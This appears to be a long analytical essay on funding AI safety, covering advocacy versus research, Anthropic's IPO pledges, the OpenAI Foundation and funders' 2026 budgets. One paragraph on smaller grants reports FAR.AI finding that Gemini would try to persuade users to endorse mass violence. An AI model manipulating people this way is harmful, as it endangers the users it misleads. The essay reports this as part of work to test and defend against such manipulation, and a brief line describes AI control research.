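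The tax deduction makes a gift to a charity cheaper. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the first 0.5% of income given away, here $25,000, earns no deduction. Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, an advocacy group would receive only $658,750, and each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charity.

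For smaller gifts, the difference can disappear. An engineer with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, because the whole gift falls within the first 0.5% of income. State taxes and gifts of shares change these calculations. Gifts to candidates' campaigns are not deductible, and a donor who sells shares to make one still owes capital gains tax, according to a reader's correction to an article in Transformer.

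Restrictions on institutions probably matter more than the tax deduction. Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, and most donor-advised funds and company matching programmes don't give to 501(c)(4) groups. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts whose donors take the deduction immediately and recommend grants later. If Anthropic employees put $1 billion into these accounts, research charities could have more money than they can spend while an advocacy group still couldn't pay a lobbyist.

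### The case for funding advocacy

*Stop donating to AI safety research* concludes that individual donors should give to advocacy groups instead of research charities, because labs may ignore a new safety method that slows them down, whereas a law can require all of them to use it. The post compares the more than $100 million the industry spent on lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which it calls the biggest safety advocacy group. It argues that large funders can't or won't close this gap, so an individual's next dollar does more for advocacy than for research.

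The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets one safety group's spending against all the lobbying that large technology companies do on any subject. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend about $30 million a year, still nearly 100 times the Action Fund's 2025 figure. But Anthropic supports some of the laws safety groups want, and Public First Action has since raised more than $80 million. Advocacy groups are no longer all short of money, so a donor would need to know which ones are and what they would do with more.

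The law may also explain less of the shortage than the post suggests. One commenter pointed out that advocacy charities such as PauseAI and Palisade are also short of money, though foundations are free to support them, and said this was because big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk. Coefficient Giving can legally fund 501(c)(4) groups and gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024. According to the post, it is cautious because it worries about its reputation. If reluctance is the main obstacle, one foundation could fix much of the problem by changing its mind, without any new donors.

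Research and advocacy also depend on each other. A law requiring labs to test models for deception would do little good if nobody had a reliable test, so the value of another lobbyist partly depends on research that donors have already funded. The post repeats, without verification, an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best advocacy groups. Public First's $15 million for Bores shows how easily a large political gift can fail.

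### What a lab will pay for

Policy work is probably the kind of safety work that companies are least likely to fund. Labs bear the cost of complying with a new safety law, so a profit-seeking lab has more reason to fund opposition to the law than support for it.

Anthropic is the main exception. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its first announcement, it cited the "vast resources" flowing to opponents of AI safeguards as a reason to give. Anthropic states that neither gift can be used to influence an election, although people sometimes describe the gifts as a lab funding candidates who favour regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, according to Sledge.

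Anthropic's gift can indirectly support election spending despite the restriction. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, the gift could pay for that work and free the other money for elections. For the same reason, Anthropic's $40 million may replace donations nearly dollar for dollar where it pays for campaigns that donors would have funded.

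Political spending by AI companies doesn't replace donations for everything donors want. The policies that Anthropic listed in February included transparency rules, controls on chip exports, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some of these benefit Anthropic commercially, such as export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. In July, Anthropic also argued that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block dangerous models, which could hurt its own sales. But no lab appears to pay for campaigns to halt AI development, and a group that relied on Anthropic's money would find it awkward to campaign against Anthropic. Donors who want either kind of campaign will have to fund it themselves.

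### Does donor spending provoke more lobbying?

A common objection to funding advocacy, also considered in the two-equilibria argument, is that companies will respond by spending more themselves. Whether the donors' money is wasted depends on how much more the companies spend.

A standard economic model of contests, associated with Gordon Tullock, gives a rough answer. Suppose donors spend *y* on passing a law, the industry spends *x* on blocking it, and the law passes with probability *y*/(*x* + *y*). If blocking the law is worth *V* to the industry, the industry keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value, at *x* = √(*Vy*) − *y*. The chance of passing is then √(*y*/*V*). The table uses an invented value of $400 million for *V*.

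| Donors spend | Industry responds with | Chance the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $53m | 16% |
| $40m | $86m | 32% |
| $100m | $100m | 50% |
| $200m | $83m | 71% |

When donors raise their spending from $10 million to $40 million, the industry raises its own from $53 million to $86 million. The chance of passing rises to 32%, rather than the 43% it would have reached if the industry had not responded, so the response cancels about two-fifths of the donors' gain. Once donors spend more than $100 million, further donations make the industry spend less, because it is then more likely to lose.

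Commercial growth makes the contest more expensive for donors. If the industry doubles in size and blocking the law becomes worth $800 million, donors must spend $200 million instead of $100 million for a 50% chance of passing it.

The 2026 elections don't show which part of the table matches real politics. Safety committees outspent the industry and Leading the Future stopped receiving donations, which fits the bottom row, but OpenAI's staff revolt and the public's hostility to data centres could explain this without any deterrence. Lobbying by the three AI companies rose in the same quarter, so some of the industry's effort may have moved from elections to lobbying in Washington, where unpopularity with voters matters less. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028.

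In the model, a dollar is also equally persuasive on both sides. If public support for regulation made each donated dollar count twice as much as an industry dollar, donors would need $50 million instead of $100 million for an even chance of passing the original law. That advantage would shrink if voters lost interest in AI before Congress voted.

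## Donations from AI company shares

The growth of the AI industry also creates donors. When a lab's valuation rises, its founders and staff own more valuable shares, and they can give some to charity. These gifts don't change how much philanthropic funding AI safety needs, but they can shrink the funding gap or turn it into a surplus.

In a typical gift, an engineer whose lab pays partly in shares moves some of them into a donor-advised fund after they have risen in value. The fund sells the shares without paying the capital gains tax the engineer would have owed on a sale, and later makes grants to charities. Founders with billions to give can set up a private foundation instead. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that donor-advised funds have no such requirement. Money in them can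 therefore take longer to reach a working charity.

### Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17 and fell to $87.64 over the next two sessions.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they own about 1.69 billion shares in total, so the pledge covers roughly 1.35 billion. Those shares were worth $79 billion at the last private price and $112 billion at the debut price. In March, Transformer had estimated the pledge's value at about $38 billion, using the valuation from a February funding round. The pledged percentage did not change, and most of the increase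 came from the share price.

Anthropic's filing for the debut describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. The founders, at least, have little need to keep their shares to stay in charge, because a company they own together holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder remains a member of that company by keeping only 2% of the shares they held at the debut.

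Anthropic has a separate scheme for employees, in which it matches the shares they pledge to charity. About half of its staff take part. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the matches would come to about $53 billion, at $95 a share. The average match would therefore be 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock earns the higher rate.

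Anthropic matches its employees' donations with shares, which dilutes other shareholders' stakes by an estimated 3%. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, presents the scheme as a cost to investors as well as a windfall for non-profits. Nolan put the third quarter's non-cash charge for it at $2 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the matching shares, called Class N stock, have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, so a charity can profit from them but can't use them to press for a safer company.

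The last commitment is from Anthropic itself. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which the company published in October 2026, announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares, but Pollard's Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) still described the 5% as a plan after the debut. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 share price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

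| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35bn | $112bn | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledges | 0.24bn | $20bn | By May 2027 for most holders |
| Company match | 0.56bn | $46bn | After employees' gifts |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85bn | $70bn | No timetable |
| **Total** | **3.0bn** | **$249bn** | |

Outside estimates put the shares pledged for donation at about a sixth of Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is roughly 20%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The outside estimates may be lower because they miss some pledges.

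None of this was available to most charities at the end of 2026. Shareholders agreed to a lock-up, a period after the stock market debut when they may not sell their shares. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though either could end sooner depending on when quarterly results come out. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

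The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety even once it starts spending. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it can give in different ways, including direct payments to specific groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic keeps safety research inside the main company because that work also has commercial value. It has also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, which excludes one of the kinds of work that labs are least likely to fund.

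### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds the largest block of charitable AI wealth. It owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, Axios, 2026) values this stake at about $130 billion, apparently based on an old valuation of the company. The stake is worth $221.5 billion at OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, 2026).

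Very little of this wealth has visibly reached AI safety. Manifund records no safety donations by the foundation in 2025. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell how much it has paid or to whom. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is therefore an estimate.

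The programme covers protection against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so only some of it fits a definition of AI safety based on severe harm. The foundation has two other priorities, curing diseases and supporting civil society, and is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects.

The $130 million is about 0.06% of the foundation's stake. Giving 1% of the stake to safety each year would be $2.2 billion, more than Manifund expects from all the main safety funders combined in 2026. One obstacle is that the foundation has very few grantmakers. It has named three people on the resilience team, who would each have to grant more than $80 million to reach Manifund's estimate. Coefficient Giving has about 75 people for its $1 billion, or roughly $13 million each. The foundation is hiring programme officers, but it has no way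 for safety groups to apply.

### How a headline sum shrinks

The most widely quoted estimate of how much AI wealth could add to philanthropy comes from a May 2026 blog post by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. The estimate starts from about $370 billion of charitable assets, so donors would have to give away 10% to 27% of them each year. At the 5% a year that foundations must pay out, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion.

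Ransohoff's figure covers all causes. The amount AI safety might receive depends on how much of their wealth donors can turn into cash, how much of that cash they pay out each year, and how much of the payout goes to safety. The table applies two sets of invented assumptions to the Anthropic founders' pledge.

| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the pledge | $112bn | $112bn |
| Amount turned into cash | 25%, or $28bn | 75%, or $84bn |
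| Paid out each year | 5%, or $1.4bn | 15%, or $12.6bn |
| Given to AI safety | 20%, or $0.28bn | 50%, or $6.3bn |

The final sum in the generous column is 22 times the cautious one, even though no single assumption is more than three times its cautious equivalent. The cautious sum would be a useful addition to what donors already give, while the generous sum would more than triple Manifund's total for 2026.

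PierreChuzeville (2026), a forum user, built a fuller model of this kind in *AI safety philanthropic capital* and describes it as a scenario, not a forecast. Its main result includes two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth. In the base case, they provide $0.41 billion for AI safety in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, after which the annual amount stays almost flat until 2035. The 2028 increase occurs because the model assumes both sources can turn shares into cash that year.

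In the model, the founders give about $3.7 billion a year to safety, or 4.7% of their $78.3 billion, while the foundation gives $3.2 billion, or 1.4% of its $221.5 billion. If the founders gave at the foundation's rate, they would give $1.1 billion a year. These rates matter more than the size of the fortunes, and there is no record of giving from which to estimate them.

Some of the model's inputs are already out of date. At the debut price the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, which would raise their contribution to about $5.3 billion a year if nothing else in the model changed. The model's main result also excludes employees, and its wider count of assets includes only $10.9 billion for them, while employees' pledges and the company match total about $66 billion in the table of Anthropic's commitments. Most employees can move their shares by May 2027, so the first large donations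 may well arrive a year before the jump in the model, from people who each have much less to give than a founder.

PierreChuzeville also estimates that in 2028 the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion on offer. Unspent money would accumulate to about $20 billion by 2032, and in 2033 the field would first be large enough to spend a full year's donations. By 2035 it could use $14.9 billion a year, more than twice what the two sources would provide.

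The first of these figures looks too low. Manifund expects the main funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, twice the model's limit for 2028. The two use different definitions. More than half of Manifund's total is Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks, and the model starts from only $0.22 billion of AI safety funding in 2025, compared with Manifund's $0.57 billion. But even without Coefficient Giving, the funders in Manifund's total expect to give about as much in 2026 as the model's limit for 2028. The later figures look optimistic because they require capacity to grow by nearly 50% a year for seven years in a field that is short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers.

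### Giving before the money arrives

The prospect of these donations has already changed what some donors do. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that a donor's dollars are worth more now than they will be later if a great deal of money is about to reach the charities the donor cares about.

The logarithmic model of safety spending gives a rough estimate of how much more good a dollar does if given earlier. In that model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If donations rose from $1.85 billion in 2026 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and nothing else changed, a dollar given in 2026 would do 3.7 times as much good as one given in 2028. If more capable models doubled the value of safety work in the meantime, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. The advantage of giving early would disappear if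 the new donors funded none of the work in question, because that work would be as short of money in 2028 as before.

Coefficient Giving seems to accept the general argument. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. That month it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, explaining that it expected considerably more funding for such work. The prospect of gifts from Anthropic's staff may therefore be leading an older funder to give sooner, the opposite of crowding out. The risk is that a funder spends down its reserves and the donors expected to replace it never appear.

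### Will the donors follow through?

The evidence from past technology fortunes is mixed. Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates created large foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took part in public philanthropy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy.

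Anthropic's donors have some unusual reasons to give sooner. Soskis expects the sense of danger around AI to make their giving more urgent, and people who believe that the next few years are decisive have little reason to set up a foundation that lasts a century. Several of the company's early leaders had also committed to giving long before they were rich. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, says that people working in AI are already giving, though Daffy works with Anthropic and benefits from increased giving.

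A pledge of income is no more binding than a pledge of shares. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warned in Transformer that people's values can drift, including those of the movement's leaders. Leif Wenar, another critic, nevertheless expects most Anthropic employees to keep their word. Callahan expects the founders to do so eventually, since there is little else to do with so much money. But if they wait until 2040, they could keep their pledges in full without helping safety during the years that worry them most.

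### When the share price falls

TechCrunch valued the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the match at $156 billion on the day trading began. Four days later, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion drop was more than six times Manifund's estimate of safety donations for all of 2026.

A donor can protect against a fall in the share price by selling once the lock-up ends and diversifying, but this works only for shares that have already been transferred. Founders who intend to give over many years and expect Anthropic to keep growing may prefer to hold their shares. The OpenAI Foundation would also struggle to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares quickly without lowering the price. PierreChuzeville notes that the two sources in the model depend on closely related events, so a bad year for AI stocks would reduce both at once.

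A safety donor could benefit from depending partly on AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend when there is more safety work to do. The danger is a financial crash that cuts donors' funds without slowing the technology much.

The invented numbers from the opening example show how this could happen. After the industry's growth, donors had $700 million to meet a need of $600 million. Suppose a crash halves both the labs' safety spending and the donors' wealth. Companies now replace $250 million of donors' work instead of $500 million, so the need rises to $850 million, while donors have $350 million. The surplus of $100 million becomes a gap of $500 million. If the crash also cut researchers' pay and slowed the labs enough to reduce the total cost of safety work from $1,200 million to $800 million, the gap would be only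 $100 million.

Non-profits have less room to adjust than one might infer from these sums. A group that doubled its staff when Anthropic traded at $97 can't lay off half of them in a bad quarter and rehire the same people in the next.

### Which safety groups would miss out

People whose wealth comes from a lab may be reluctant to fund groups that oppose it. An Effective Altruism Forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors in the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were unlikely to get much of the money, and groups doing evaluations, alignment research and pragmatic policy work would do best.

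Part of the bias is financial and depends on whether donors still hold the shares. Suppose a donor-advised fund has $100 million in Anthropic stock and is considering a $1 million grant to a campaign with a 1% chance of halving the share price. The expected loss on the shares is $500,000, so the grant in effect costs $1.5 million. If the fund sold its Anthropic shares first, there would be no extra cost. Employees could still lose money on shares they own personally, and founders can keep some influence over stock they give away. Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, according to the exhibits to Anthropic's filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

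Selling the shares wouldn't remove a bias that comes from shared beliefs. Many staff at safety non-profits belong to the same social circles as Anthropic employees and see AI risk in much the same way. Someone who joined Anthropic because they thought a careful lab should be at the frontier has already rejected the main argument for PauseAI, and could turn down its grant application in good faith.

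AI company staff have not so far shown a bias against regulation in general. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who favoured AI safety laws, including Alex Bores. Senior staff at several labs later signed the statement supporting an international effort to pace AI. A grant to a group that wants to stop Anthropic in particular would be stronger evidence, but no public example has emerged.

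One reply is that donors can leave the choice to independent advisers. Longview Philanthropy designs giving plans for people who donate at least $1 million a year. Coefficient Giving seeks partners who can give more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed a head of philanthropic advice to expand this work. These advisers spend all their time comparing grants and don't report to a lab. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, also moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

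Advice of this kind can reduce conflicts of interest, but it can also make the field more dependent on one funder's views. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies too large a share of AI safety funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. If hundreds of Anthropic employees follow its recommendations, they will add hardly any independent judgement to the field, and a group that Coefficient turned down will be no better off.

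Other funders could offset the bias without changing any Anthropic employee's mind. If employees gave $100 million to alignment groups that Coefficient now supports, Coefficient could move the same amount to evaluators such as METR, which refuse much of the industry's money, or to campaigns that lab staff dislike. The investor Jaan Tallinn already prioritizes restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches for AI. The employees' donations would then indirectly support work they would never have funded themselves. This depends on the older funders being willing to redirect their money, and Coefficient has been wary of some of the same groups.

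Accepting the money also carries a reputational risk. The forum user warned that opponents could portray organisations funded by AI shareholders as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". That accusation would harm a group that testifies about Anthropic in Congress more than one that studies the mathematics of neural networks.

### Money for other causes

Much of the wealth will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard found charities in global health, cash transfers and animal welfare preparing for it. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and secured investment to supply many more phones. Peter Singer, the philosopher who influenced many donors in technology, called the wealth a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least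 one Anthropic co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

The founders' stated reasons for giving also extend well beyond safety. Amodei presented the 80% pledge in an essay on the risks of AI, but connected it to the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A donor with that concern might prefer to support displaced workers, which would still fulfil the pledge.

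The company's own gifts follow this pattern. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. These commitments total $400 million, ten times the $40 million it has given to Public First Action. They are weak evidence of how its employees will donate, since the company pays for safety research directly and has less reason to fund it through gifts.

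Politics could push donors further towards conventional causes. The Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and Olson reports that a former White House official publicised a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared the value of saving adults and infants. For a founder who wanted to avoid such attacks, donating to a food bank would be safer than donating to a group that warns of human extinction.

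Gifts to other causes can still help AI safety indirectly. If Anthropic employees paid for bed nets that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have bought, Coefficient could spend more on AI. But its larger commitment to GiveWell suggests that, for now, it doesn't plan to withdraw from global health as new donors arrive.

### The comparison with FTX

Safety groups have already seen one major donor's fortune collapse. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised large sums to causes linked to effective altruism through the FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some charities lost grants they had expected, and others faced demands to return money they had received.

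Kaufman argues that Anthropic's donors pose a smaller risk than FTX did. FTX's money came from fraud, so its victims could claim it back from charities. Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so charities could keep their gifts even if the AI industry later collapsed. Anthropic also has a real product and revenue, which makes a sudden fall in its value to zero much less likely.

A fall in an AI company's share price wouldn't force charities to return donations they had already received, but it could stop them from receiving money they had been promised. Suppose a founder pledged a non-profit $10 million a year for five years, and the shares lost 80% of their value after the first payment. The non-profit would keep the first $10 million, but the other $40 million might never come. If it had signed a long lease and hired 30 people on the strength of that pledge, it would face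 much the same crisis as an FTX grantee.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to play a large role. Having hundreds of employees give separately would protect a charity if one of them changed their mind, but not if Anthropic's share price fell, since that would affect them all at once. A safety group could protect itself better by asking for several years of funding up front, in cash, before it hires anyone.

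## What donors have funded and what they say is missing

Manifund expects the 13 main safety funders to give a total of $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $0.57 billion in 2025. The 2026 total combines grants already made with targets and guesses, so the last column of the table shows where each 2026 amount comes from.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
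| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own announced allocation |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m | Its plan for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main round |
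| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants to November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | $10m | A €50m pledge spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations to November, extended to a full year |
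| Transformative AI Fund | $1m | $4m | Money left by the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **$0.57bn** | **$1.85bn** | |

The largest figure is probably about right for AI alone, though Manifund describes it as an allocation to all catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) forecasts more than $1 billion in 2026 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). That forecast excludes biosecurity grants, which were worth over $150 million by September.

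Outsiders can trace only about half of the $1 billion. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database listed 88 grants for 2026 in the two relevant funds, worth $287 million. At least three large grants, together worth about $240 million, were missing from the database.

Coefficient's figures are also commitments, which can cover several years of work. It committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. If both count in full towards 2026, they add more than $138 million to that year's total but fund only about $58 million of work a year. The jump from 2025 to 2026 therefore overstates the growth in the work donors are funding each year.

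Some dollars appear in the table twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The overlap is small, since removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons would lower the 2026 total by only $64 million, or 3.5%. A bigger concern is that the 13 funders listed draw on only a few fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and helped to fund Lightcone's first round.

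With more cautious values for the least certain figures, the total is about $1.55 billion, still 2.7 times the 2025 figure. This assumes that the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalising in June and that Longview only repeats the $75 million it directed to all causes in 2025. It also assumes that Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August and that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives the $25 million estimated in Manifund's separate grants database. The 2025 figure is a little low because it leaves out Astralis.

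This caution is reasonable, since announced plans don't always turn into grants. The Navigation Fund, technology founder Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised.

### What the largest grants bought

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the Tactical Opportunities Fund together expect to give in 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions suggest Coefficient wasn't sure such a new organisation could spend the full amount well.

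Resolution aims to find ways of aligning superintelligent AI that deserve more confidence than current methods, or evidence of why the problem is hard. Its researchers will use AI models to help develop mathematical theory and run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. Resolution says the grant puts this research on a more even footing with the labs. It promises salaries well above the norm at non-profits and universities, though it won't match the labs' share awards.

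AI labs also fund alignment research, so the crowding-out argument applies to Resolution more than to most grantees. The risk of crowding out is probably modest, because much of Resolution's theory concerns systems far more capable than today's, which labs have little commercial reason to study.

Redwood's grant supports work on AI control, the design of safety measures that still hold if a model tries to get around them. Epoch's grant is more than double its total funding from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years, and will roughly triple its capacity to track AI progress and test models. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that companies often have little commercial incentive to produce reliable public data of this kind. Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that will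 encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Some earlier grants supported work before it had commercial or government uses, and may have made those uses possible. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a set of tests of hacking ability developed at Stanford, which evaluators now use on frontier models before release. It also supported Theorem, which began as a research non-profit and became a start-up that checks AI-written code.

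### Gaps a smaller donor found

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth just under $1.2 million in total, less than a hundredth of Resolution's. Most of the money went to developing tests for whether models manipulate people, with $500,000 for FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research. Manipulation is one of the risks covered by the EU's rules on frontier AI, which the EU AI Office gained the power to enforce in August 2026, but according to Founders Pledge the office lacked the staff to test for it.

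FAR.AI, a non-profit, had already shown that outside testing can prompt company spending instead of displacing it. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone made the same request directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

Another $63,000 paid for a public dashboard of test results. Researchers often don't record their test conditions, so they can get different scores from the same model on the same test. A shared format makes the results comparable. The remaining $400,000 or so went to a British think tank defending the UK's AI safety institutions and to a Berlin group that coordinates about 130 organisations.

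Founders Pledge calls these gaps urgent while asking readers to donate, which is a reason to give its judgement somewhat less weight. But the deadline in Brussels was real, and it was set by law, so at least part of this need arose because governments took on new duties, not directly because companies invested more.

### Why grants have grown

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is expected to commit $1 billion in 2026. This growth shows that Coefficient considers more projects worth funding, but not that commercial investment created the need for them. Grants would also grow if Coefficient approved them faster or became more willing to spend.

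Coefficient dropped several steps from its reviews, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its staff also encourage strong groups to be more ambitious, with larger budgets for computing and salaries. A non-profit's budget request is a poor independent measure of need because the funder may have asked for a higher number.

Commercial growth is one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending more, mainly because it suggests urgency. The September post cites rapid technical progress and the labs' unprecedented revenue growth as grounds for expecting transformative AI sooner. A foundation that expects to have less time may spend faster even if the amount of work hasn't changed. Coefficient also wants the field to be ready for new donors, many of whom would owe their wealth to AI companies.

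Higher prices explain some of the growth, but probably not most of it. If every cost had risen by 31%, as the midpoint of METR's advertised pay range did, the work Coefficient funded for $351 million in 2025 would have cost about $460 million in 2026. That accounts for $109 million of the roughly $650 million increase.

To test whether company investment caused the rest, someone would have to estimate what donors would have funded if the labs had grown more slowly, and nobody seems to have done that. The mix of grants is also inconclusive. Funding for Epoch's public data fits the theory that donors pay for what companies neglect, but Coefficient's biggest grant went to alignment, which the labs also fund heavily.

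### Are outside donors' dollars worth more?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving argued that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least valuable ones Good Ventures was still willing to make.

Good Ventures turns down some good opportunities, such as funding certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their audience, so a group lobbying in Brussels gains from European funders. Coefficient makes mistakes that other donors can correct. It admits it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some of that research.

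Coefficient also argued that AI safety as a whole had too little money, and estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate change. This supports giving to AI safety, but it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more good than one from Good Ventures, because a general shortage makes both more valuable.

The strongest support for the claim comes from groups where a new donor's dollar brings in about one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar does *v* times as much good at such a group as at Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar adds *v* and moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to one worth *v*, for a total gain of 2*v* − 1. If the group is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, the outside dollar does twice as much good as a dollar spent on that grant. If the group is three times as good, the outside dollar does five times as much.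 If the group is no better than the marginal grant, the match adds nothing.

Coefficient didn't publish a calculation behind its range, and it made the claim while recruiting large donors, which gave it a reason to make outside giving look attractive. But in making the claim, Coefficient also conceded that Good Ventures' last grants were several times worse than others available, which a funder's adviser would not usually volunteer.

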